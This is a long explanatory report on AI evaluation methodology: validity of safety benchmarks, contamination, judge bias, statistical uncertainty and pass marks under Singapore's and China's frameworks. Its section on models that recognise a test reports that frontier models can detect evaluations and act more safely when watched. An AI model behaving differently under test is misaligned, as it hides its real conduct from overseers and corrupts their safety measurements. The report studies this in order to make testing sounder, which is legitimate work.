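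Another example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant in the US will reoffend. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will appear to reoffend more.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about how to measure a concept from disagreements about what it means. People who share a definition of fairness can use evidence to choose between two tests of it, but the choice between demographic parity and equalised odds is a dispute about what fairness means, and therefore about values. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about those values openly, because the people a system affects can't easily join a debate about formulas.

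Wallach and colleagues say such disputes belong at the definition stage, before evaluators build a test. The definition should include indicators, which are things an observer can count. In their example of demeaning text, these might be comparisons to animals and comparisons to diseases. Adding the two counts treats both kinds of comparison as equally bad, which is a judgement somebody should defend.

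Wallach and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to revise a definition because of cost or feasibility. This is reasonable if the evaluators publish the change. Otherwise the concept can gradually narrow to whatever was easy to count, much as Singapore's baseline reduced data governance to memorisation.

### Seven kinds of validity

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about whether a test measures what it should. The table applies them to the baseline's toxicity test, RealToxicityPrompts scored by Perspective.

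| Kind of validity | What to ask | The toxicity test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | Continuing half a sentence suits older models better than chatbots |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept? | It covers short continuations but not abuse that builds up over a conversation |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same concept? | Its makers agreed with Perspective on 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2 |
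| Discriminant | Is it unaffected by other things? | No. Harmless mentions of gay people and the use of African American English can raise the score |
| Predictive | Does it predict later results? | An evaluator could compare scores before release with users' complaints afterwards |
| Hypothesis | Does the score change when theory predicts it should? | Yes. Further training on non-toxic text lowered GPT-2's toxicity |
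| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Developers may make models avoid talking about some groups |

The evidence is mixed, so the test may be good enough for some uses but not others. It could help a developer check whether a change in training made a model ruder, but is a poor basis for comparing how two models write about gay people. Wallach and colleagues recommend checking validity again whenever somebody uses a test in a new setting.

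Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* reduces the problem to three questions: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and what evidence connects them? Its example is the conclusion that a system has expert-level mathematical reasoning because it solves olympiad problems, although such reasoning also requires common sense and adaptability. Claims about principles often involve the same leap. Suppose a model has a bias score close to zero on BBQ:

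| Claim | What the claim needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| The model's answers to these questions did not lean towards stereotypes | Correct scoring and the model's accuracy |
| It would do equally well on similar questions | A representative set of questions that the model has not seen |
| It rarely stereotypes people in ordinary use | Similar results from stories, conversations and other realistic tasks |
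| It treats people fairly | Tests of decisions and quality of service, and a defence of the chosen definition of fairness |

Bias tests often give conflicting results, so even the third claim needs several tests. A better BBQ score alone can never establish the fourth claim.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark papers deal with validity. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for terms such as "benchmark" and "language model" and found 2,189 matches. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, which 29 experts then reviewed. The experts kept 445 and recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its questions, scored the answers and justified its claims.

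| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Uses only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Chooses questions only because they are easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested concepts. This problem was common in alignment benchmarks, which often test for qualities such as "harmlessness". Scores can also mislead when a test uses convenient questions. For example, the AIME mathematics exam forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

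Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the concept, including what the test leaves out.
- Measure only that concept, so that a model doesn't lose marks for an unrelated difficulty such as the answer format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Check whether the questions are in models' training data, and keep some questions private.
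- Report uncertainty when comparing models.
- Examine the mistakes that models make.
- Justify the claim that the test measures the concept.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and conclude that it is a generally valid test of school mathematics. But its creators also present it as a test of reasoning, and Bean and colleagues think this wider claim needs a clearer explanation. Similarly, fairness is broader than what a BBQ score measures.

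The percentages are approximate because experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. More importantly, it counts what papers discuss and doesn't assess whether their tests are valid. A paper could define its concept and report uncertainty correctly but still use a poor test.

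### Do safety scores just track capability?

A test of safety has poor discriminant validity if its score mostly reflects general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capabilities and training compute. Developers could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The paper proposes that safety research pursue goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capabilities.

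With a correlation of 0.8, for example, capability would account statistically for 64% of the variation in safety scores. An evaluator can look at the remainder by predicting each model's safety score from its capability:

| | Predicted safety score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Model B | 85 | 86 | +1 |

Model B has the higher score, but model A did much better than expected from its capability. The gap between actual and expected scores is what matters for deciding which safety methods to fund. Somebody choosing a model should look at the actual score instead, because users benefit from correct answers whether they come from safety work or from a larger training run.

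A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that a test fails to measure safety. It also can't establish the cause, since developers with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety. The relationship can reverse between generations of models. In 2021, larger models were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA. A developer who wants credit for a safety method should compare the same model with and without it.

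### Test questions in the training data

If a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and would get a share *a* of the rest right, its score will be:

Score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised a quarter of the answers would score 70%. Evaluators can detect the memorisation by holding back some equally difficult questions, on which the model would score about 60%. Bean and colleagues cite a test of this kind for GSM8K, where performance dropped significantly on new, similar questions.

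Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that developers can use published questions to generate more training material, so evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of their questions to reduce the risk substantially. In July 2026, NIST in the United States announced a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the agency cautioned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

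Keeping the test questions secret doesn't fully solve the problem. As developers compete on a popular benchmark, they tend to adopt methods that suit it, even if no model ever sees the questions. They start to optimise the measure instead of the aim behind it, a pattern that *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) connects with Goodhart's work on monetary policy. A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test.

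### Tests that are too easy

When the best models all score close to 100%, errors in the answer key start to matter. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score 97%. A model could score 99% only by matching some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorised the key.

High scores on safety tests may mean that developers have fixed the unsafe behavior or that the prompts are too simple to elicit it. The averages of 0.90 to 0.98 on HELM Safety fit either explanation, but testing with harder prompts about the same hazards could distinguish between them.

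### Models that recognise a test

A model could behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested, but this wouldn't increase its knowledge of, for example, chemistry. Gasser and colleagues report direct evidence that frontier models can detect an evaluation and its purpose. Apollo Research (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell testing from deployment and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely.

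Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, the evaluator will find violations in only 1% of the answers. Running more prompts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance by government bodies from nine countries and the EU. Under this guidance, evaluators should report such remarks and discuss how they affect the results. But a model may detect a test without writing that it has, and researchers are still working on how to measure that.

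Evaluators can also rewrite test prompts to look more like real messages and see whether behaviour gets worse. They should first confirm that both versions ask for the same thing, since the rewritten request may be harder to recognise as harmful. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, including their internal workings.

### Errors by judges

Judges can favour an answer because of its position, its length or its similarity to their own writing. To check for position bias, an evaluator can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose models A and B each win 35 of 100 pairs regardless of order, and the judge picks whichever answer comes first in the other 30. Model A would win 65% when its answers come first and 35% when they come second. Averaging both orders gives 50%.

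To check for length bias, the evaluator can pad some answers without adding information and see whether their marks rise. To check whether judge models prefer their own text, the evaluator can have some people, as well as judge models from several developers, mark the same answers. A judge model that rates its own developer's model much higher than the others do is suspect.

Legal rules are particularly difficult to apply. In a 2026 study of judges applying EU rules, agreement with human labels ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement on a yes-or-no label. Some disagreement may come from the rules, because if lawyers interpret a duty differently, there is no single correct answer. Evaluators should therefore measure how often people agree with one another before attributing low agreement to errors by the judge.

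The network recommends checking judges against people on a representative sample. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses the sample to correct the judge's overall result. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers as toxic, and people label a random 500 of them. The judge flags 13% of the 500 and people flag 9%, so the judge's rate is about four percentage points too high. Subtracting four points from 12% gives an estimate of 8%. The correction has its own margin of error, and it assumes that the human labels are right.

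### How much a score could vary

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, which is roughly the range of scores to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with other, similar questions. A second model with 87 right would have an interval of about 79% to 92%, so the test is weak evidence that the second model is better.

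One model can still be better than another when their intervals overlap. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the intervals would still overlap slightly. But if the second model got 60 questions right that the first got wrong, and the first got only 20 right that the second got wrong, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Evaluators should compare models question by question when both have taken the same test.

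NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, known as AI 800-3 and published in February 2026, distinguishes between two quantities:

- **Benchmark accuracy** is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark.
- **Generalised accuracy** is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

If a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalised accuracy could still be between about 71% and 87%, because another 100 questions might be easier or harder. Running the same questions again cannot remove that uncertainty. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

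NIST recommends stating which quantity a score represents and the assumptions behind the calculation. It demonstrates one method, a generalised linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In a simple version, the log odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the evaluator estimates both from the results. This method often gives narrower uncertainty intervals than a simple average, but only if its assumptions are sound.

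The method can also show differences that don't appear in an average. A set of models averaged about 83% on both questions about simple tables and questions about logical fallacies. The models tended to get the same result each time they saw a given table question, but some table questions were much harder than others. Their results on the fallacy questions varied more between attempts at the same question.

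None of this makes a test valid, because generalised accuracy extends a result only to similar questions, not to the concept they are meant to measure. A million more questions in BBQ's format would measure stereotyping in multiple-choice answers very precisely, but would provide no evidence about stereotyping in loan decisions.

### What official guidance asks of evaluators

In January 2026, NIST published the initial draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. The network's guidance in July still cited the draft. The draft advises evaluators to define their objectives, choose suitable benchmarks, document the settings, analyse uncertainty and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. It also advises them to consider releasing results for individual questions, and describes publishing transcripts as an emerging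 practice.

In comments on the draft, Princeton University researchers pointed out that it doesn't ask evaluators to record an agent's own confidence and compare it with the results. They also wanted reports to describe the worst failures and specify whether a person will check the system's work. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* praised the advice on agents but asked for behavioural safety to be a separate subject and for reports that non-technical readers can use. Civil rights groups wanted tests for discrimination.

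The network's guidance builds on the draft and further advises outside evaluators to decide why they are testing, define the concept they want to measure and explain why the benchmark measures it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) adds advice from the French institute INESIA to work out before testing which results would change the next step.

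The network also tells evaluators not to adjust prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, using 70–80% of the set for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test, though the right split depends on the size of the set. This prevents evaluators from choosing a prompt because it suits the final questions, but it makes the result less precise because fewer questions count toward the score. For a model with 80% accuracy, 250 questions give a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000.

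The guidance's most useful warning is that automation can push evaluators towards concepts that machines can easily score. Evaluators should therefore decide whether to automate the marking, not assume that they will. But the guidance leaves out tests of propensities, such as toxicity and stereotyping, so it doesn't directly cover much of Singapore's baseline. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, which is where evaluators have to justify using a score to support a claim about a principle.

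*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST released in August, may fill part of this gap. It describes how to design tests around an organisation's own goals. Such tests should be more relevant to a particular use, but their results will be harder to compare between organisations.

### What a report should contain

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to publish at least:

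- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- what they measured and how
- the model's version and settings
- the uncertainty and limitations of the result
- any conflicts of interest

Test designers can withhold details that would help attackers or let model developers train on the questions, but they should still describe how they built and checked the test.

A toxicity result might read: "We generated 25 continuations for each of 1,000 English prompts, using version 2.1 with its filter switched off. For 120 prompts (12%, 95% interval 10–14%), at least one continuation was toxic. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 90% of 500 texts. We did not test conversations or other languages." A reader can check this result and decide whether it applies to a particular product, which is harder with "our model is safe and fair".

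Conflicts of interest matter because the evaluator chooses the definition, the questions and the judge. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote the evaluations used to govern it, and that the results also serve as marketing. A developer can report accurate scores but only for the tests on which its model does well. One remedy is to publish the list of tests before running them and then report all the results.

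## Pass marks, and testing the application as well as the model

A test can be valid and accurately reported without showing whether a product is good enough to release. Someone also has to set a pass mark, which Singapore's 2023 baseline did not do. IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines that reached version 1.0 in January 2026, leaves the pass mark to each organisation and moves the testing from the model to the application.

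### From five attributes to five risks

The Starter Kit covers five risks, which closely match the attributes of 2023:

| Attribute, 2023 | Risk, 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Hallucination and inaccuracy | Adds agreement with the organisation's own documents, and declining questions outside the application's subject |
| Bias | Bias in decision making | Concentrates on decisions about people; stereotypes move to undesirable content |
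| Toxicity generation | Undesirable content | Adds illegal content, help with crime and breaches of company policy |
| Data governance | Data leakage | Covers any sensitive information the application might reveal |
| Robustness | Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Concentrates on attacks |

The treatment of robustness changed the most. IMDA now wants tests for all five risks to include harmless variations such as misspellings and rewordings, instead of testing robustness separately. The broader category of undesirable content covers help with crime, which the 2023 baseline did not test. Data leakage now includes customer records that an application can look up, but not the recitation of a novel, which reveals nothing sensitive.

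Bias was added after the 2025 consultation draft, which had only the other four risks, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. IMDA and its foundation wrote both lists, so the close match between them is weak evidence that other organisations would choose the same five risks.

### What stays universal

IMDA concludes that no universal baseline can apply to all applications. For example, a tool that diagnoses patients needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries. IMDA still uses the term "baseline safety and reliability", but an application achieves this by meeting the thresholds its own organisation has set, so two applications could both achieve it without sharing any tests.

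The list of risks to consider stays the same for everyone. Three other things vary:

- **Relevance.** Singapore Airlines considered five similar risks for the search assistant on its website. After taking existing safeguards into account, it tested for only one of them, inaccurate or incomplete answers, as described in Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*.
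- **Tests.** IMDA lists public benchmarks for three of the risks, but not for biased decisions or for data leakage, which depends on the data each application can reach.
- **Thresholds.** An invented fact does little harm in a poem but could injure a patient.

Organisations can misjudge which risks are relevant. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot for which data leakage "could be less of a concern" because only staff use it, although not all hospital staff are entitled to see every patient's records. IMDA partly guards against such mistakes by advising organisations to run a small, simple test even for risks that seem unimportant. The closest thing to a universal baseline in the Starter Kit is to consider all five risks and run at least a quick test for each.

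### Why testing the model is not enough

Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) work mostly at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. In *Measuring What Matters: A Framework for Evaluating Safety Risks in Real-World LLM Applications*, they cite several ways that building an application can make a model less safe. Fine-tuning the model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards, and so can connecting it to a store of documents or slightly changing its standing instructions. Filters can make the application safer, so a model's score may overstate or understate how safe the product is.

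Testers can treat the application as a black box, sending it prompts as a user would and grading its answers. This shows whether the application works but not why it fails. The testing company Resaro therefore tested the Singapore Airlines assistant in two stages, using 2,800 questions. It first compared each answer with a reference answer, claim by claim, to find unsupported claims and omissions. It then checked whether the assistant had found the right documents and kept to them. If an answer about visas is wrong because the assistant retrieved the wrong page, a better language model may not help.

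Testing the parts can also expose faults when the final answer is correct. An assistant might retrieve an irrelevant document and still answer a question about a policy correctly from the model's memory. That answer will be out of date when the policy changes.

Applications that take actions need further checks. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, July 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that processes the wrong refund or falsely claims to have taken an action. A tester who reads only the agent's final message would miss both. The institute recommends examining the steps as well as the outcome, in a test environment that reproduces the agent's real tools without affecting live systems.

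Model testing is still necessary, because a company that rents a model can add a filter but usually can't retrain the model. Goh and colleagues warn that application testing could shift the burden away from frontier model developers, and they want it to complement those developers' own tests.

### Absolute and comparative thresholds

IMDA describes two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold is a fixed figure. IMDA recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark for illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, and for high-stakes topics, such as self-harm. Regulations may set other figures. IMDA calls these non-negotiable limits "hard gates".

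The zero-failure rule applies to the test set, and IMDA accepts that the application may still produce such content in rare cases. The developer is supposed to fix each failure and test again until none remain. A fix that works only for the tested prompts would pass if the retest used the same prompts, so the retest should include new ones.

Where no fixed figure is obvious, an organisation can use a comparative threshold. IMDA suggests requiring the application to do at least as well as one of these:

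- a person doing the same job
- similar applications
- the model it is built on
- its own previous version

Comparing each version only with the previous one can let scores fall gradually. If a team accepts any new version that scores no more than one point below the last, the score could fall ten points over ten releases without any release failing. Comparing every new version with the same old one would prevent this. IMDA also suggests basing a threshold on a quick trial when nothing else is available. This is the weakest option, because the threshold would reflect how the application already performs rather than what its users need.

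IMDA advises setting thresholds before testing. This makes the organisation decide up front which failures it can accept, and it prevents "moving goalposts". Without a fixed threshold, a team that planned to require 97% and then scored 95.5% could easily find reasons why 95% was enough.

The organisation may still revise a threshold afterwards, for example by raising it if the failures are worse than expected or lowering it if another safeguard limits the harm. IMDA wants evidence and a written record for any change. Outsiders could judge the change only if the organisation also published the original figure.

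### Litmus: 95% of 1,600 prompts

*Litmus*, GovTech's testing service for government applications, is still labelled a proof of concept. According to IMDA, it has 1,600 prompts on security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content, and its default threshold is 95% safe responses. An application can therefore give 80 unsafe responses and pass. The reasoning is that most users are harmless, a few will try moderately clever attacks, and no application can resist every attack. Agencies can change this threshold.

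If the prompts are independent and representative of the prompts that matter, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,600) ≈ 0.011

The test is therefore good at separating applications that are clearly above or below the threshold, but not those close to it:

| True rate of safe responses | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
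| 94% | About 5% |
| 95% | About 50% |
| 96% | About 98% |

Results for a single category are less certain. With 400 prompts, the margin would be about two points.

Even a perfect score leaves some risk. A tester who sees no failures in 1,600 prompts can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.19% (3 divided by 1,600). At that rate, a million similar prompts would produce about 1,900 unsafe responses. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

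Both assumptions are doubtful. Testers write such prompts to provoke bad responses, so the failure rate among ordinary users is probably lower, while a determined attacker may succeed more often than the test prompts do. Prompts also resemble one another. In an earlier pilot with two chatbots, Goh and colleagues used 1,600 basic prompts and another 33,600 made by adding attack templates to them, an average of 21 versions of each. The larger set provides much more information about attacks, but it doesn't cover 33,600 separate topics.

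The meaning of "safe" matters as much as the sample size. Goh and colleagues suggest using refusals as a practical proxy for safety when an organisation wants its application to avoid a subject. Their example is a refund chatbot that should decline to discuss self-harm, even if its answer would have been safe and kind. Refusing may protect the company legally, but a helpline number would serve someone in distress better than a bare refusal. An application could therefore score 95% by behaving in a way that is worse for the user.

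The decision depends on more than the pass mark. Any harmful specialised advice, or output that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever the overall score. Conversely, Goh and colleagues argue that an application with a poor score may still be fit to release if, for example, users have to log in, which makes attacks less likely. That argument works for deliberate abuse, but requiring a login doesn't protect honest users from bad advice.

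### China's fixed pass marks

China sets figures in a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025) issued and which took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly covers public AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their official registration. The standard is recommended, not mandatory, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

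The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medicine. The main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of all 31. A reference appendix gives the details:

| Test | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of outputs | A bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 1,000 drawn at random for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% acceptable in each |
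| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of at least 500, with at least 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of at least 500, with at least 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |

The limits on refusals are a strength because they penalise over-refusal as well as unsafe answers. Providers must also update the question banks at least monthly, which makes it harder to train a model on a fixed set.

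However, the fixed pass mark does not make scores comparable. The standard specifies how many questions a bank needs and which risks it must cover, but not which questions to ask. One provider's model could score 95% on easy questions while a safer model scored 90% on hard ones. The standard's 90% pass mark also can't be compared with Litmus's 95%, because it applies to the model's output before any filter, while Litmus tests the finished application.

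A national list also writes a government's values into the test. The first group of risks in China's list includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. A model that accurately described a government failure might lose marks in China but gain them on a factuality test elsewhere. CSET, which published an English translation in May 2026, questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

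### What a single grade hides

The Chinese pass rate combines results for all 31 risks. If a bank has 2,000 questions and 50 are about ethnic discrimination, a model could fail all 50 and still score 97.5%. It could fail every question on four risks with 50 questions each and still score 90%.

Averaging scores for separate attributes causes the same problem. Here are two imaginary applications, with the percentage of tests each passed:

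| Risk | Application A | Application B |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 99 | 93 |
| Biased decisions | 98 | 93 |
| Undesirable content | 99 | 93 |
| Data leakage | 70 | 93 |
| Adversarial prompts | 99 | 93 |
| **Average** | **93** | **93** |

Application A leaked data in 30% of its tests, but the average doesn't show this. A geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, would lower A's grade only to about 92. Giving data leakage a larger weight would help here, but somebody would have to justify that weight, and another application might fail on something else. An average makes sense only if success in one area can make up for failure in another, and accurate answers don't make up for leaking customers' medical records.

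A better rule is to require the application to reach a separate threshold for each relevant risk. However, having more thresholds makes a good application more likely to miss at least one. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77% chance of passing all five. Organisations could use new prompts to retest an application that narrowly fails, but they should limit the number of attempts in advance, or a bad application will eventually pass by luck.

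Reporting attributes separately doesn't help if each score is too imprecise. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* sensibly scores three areas separately. In one area, it gives each model 50 prompts in each of four settings. A score of 88% puts a model in the top third, and 84% puts it in the bottom third. Even if all 200 answers were independent, the margin of error would be nearly five points, so a model could easily change groups by chance.

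### What companies chose to test

The Global AI Assurance Pilot provides some evidence about how organisations choose tests without a set list. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) and IMDA matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates. Sixteen of the applications were already live, some only for a limited group.

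The foundation counted 15 applications for which inaccuracy or poor robustness was a priority. Breaches of industry rules were a priority for nine, unsafe content for nine, and unfair bias for five. Only five applications were tested with standard benchmarks, while ten were tested by simulating unusual situations and nine with data specific to the application. This supports IMDA's view that one set of tests can't serve everyone. For example, a public benchmark can't show whether a summariser recommends the right follow-up for a patient at a particular hospital.

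The testing of CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp, shows how to combine the methods. IMDA reports that Advai, which tested the service, started with public sets of attacks, then wrote 386 prompts of its own, including doctored content and imitations of scams. The public sets gave a quick first impression, but Advai needed its own prompts to find weaknesses specific to the service.

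The pilot is better evidence of how companies test their applications than of whether the testing works. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the report can't show whether the applications were safe or whether testing made them safer. The companies also chose their own priorities. Damage to reputation was a priority as often as unfair bias, and transparency towards users was a priority for only one application. A company may overlook a risk that falls mainly on other people, such as job applicants who never learn why a tool rejected them.

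Several participants wanted common standards and accreditation for testers, so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result. Without them, a company can look for a tester whose methods suit its product.

### Testing as one part of oversight

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concludes that evaluations alone cannot establish that a model, or an application built on it, is safe for people and society in real conditions. The British research institute reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society.

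The reasons are partly technical, since laboratory results may not carry over to real use and a small later change can undo a safeguard. The institute's other reasons concern power. Developers can choose which tests to run, outside evaluators often lack access, and the people a system affects rarely help design the tests. Interviewees also reported that poor results did not always change a company's decision to release a model, and a pass mark has little value if missing it has no consequences.

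The institute therefore wants regulators to be able to block unsafe releases, and companies to combine testing with incident reporting and monitoring after release. At the time, it considered evaluations most useful for exploring risks, less useful for investigating a particular company, and least ready for use as a condition for a licence. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and outside access has improved at some frontier developers since 2024. The argument about consequences still applies to the Starter Kit, which is voluntary and lets the organisation that wants to release a product set the product's pass mark.

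Official guidance is nevertheless moving towards tests that organisations design for themselves. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation) was open for comment until 6 October 2026 and sets out a four-stage method for building them. The organisation puts the system through "events" and uses "tools" to collect data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. NIST intends the method to work for anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent.

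Singapore AISI lists comparing results from such tailored tests as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards. In the meantime, organisations in the same industry could agree on a small set of common tests and run them alongside their own. Hospitals, for example, could all test their summarisers on the same 200 anonymised reports, then add cases from their own specialities and publish both sets of results.
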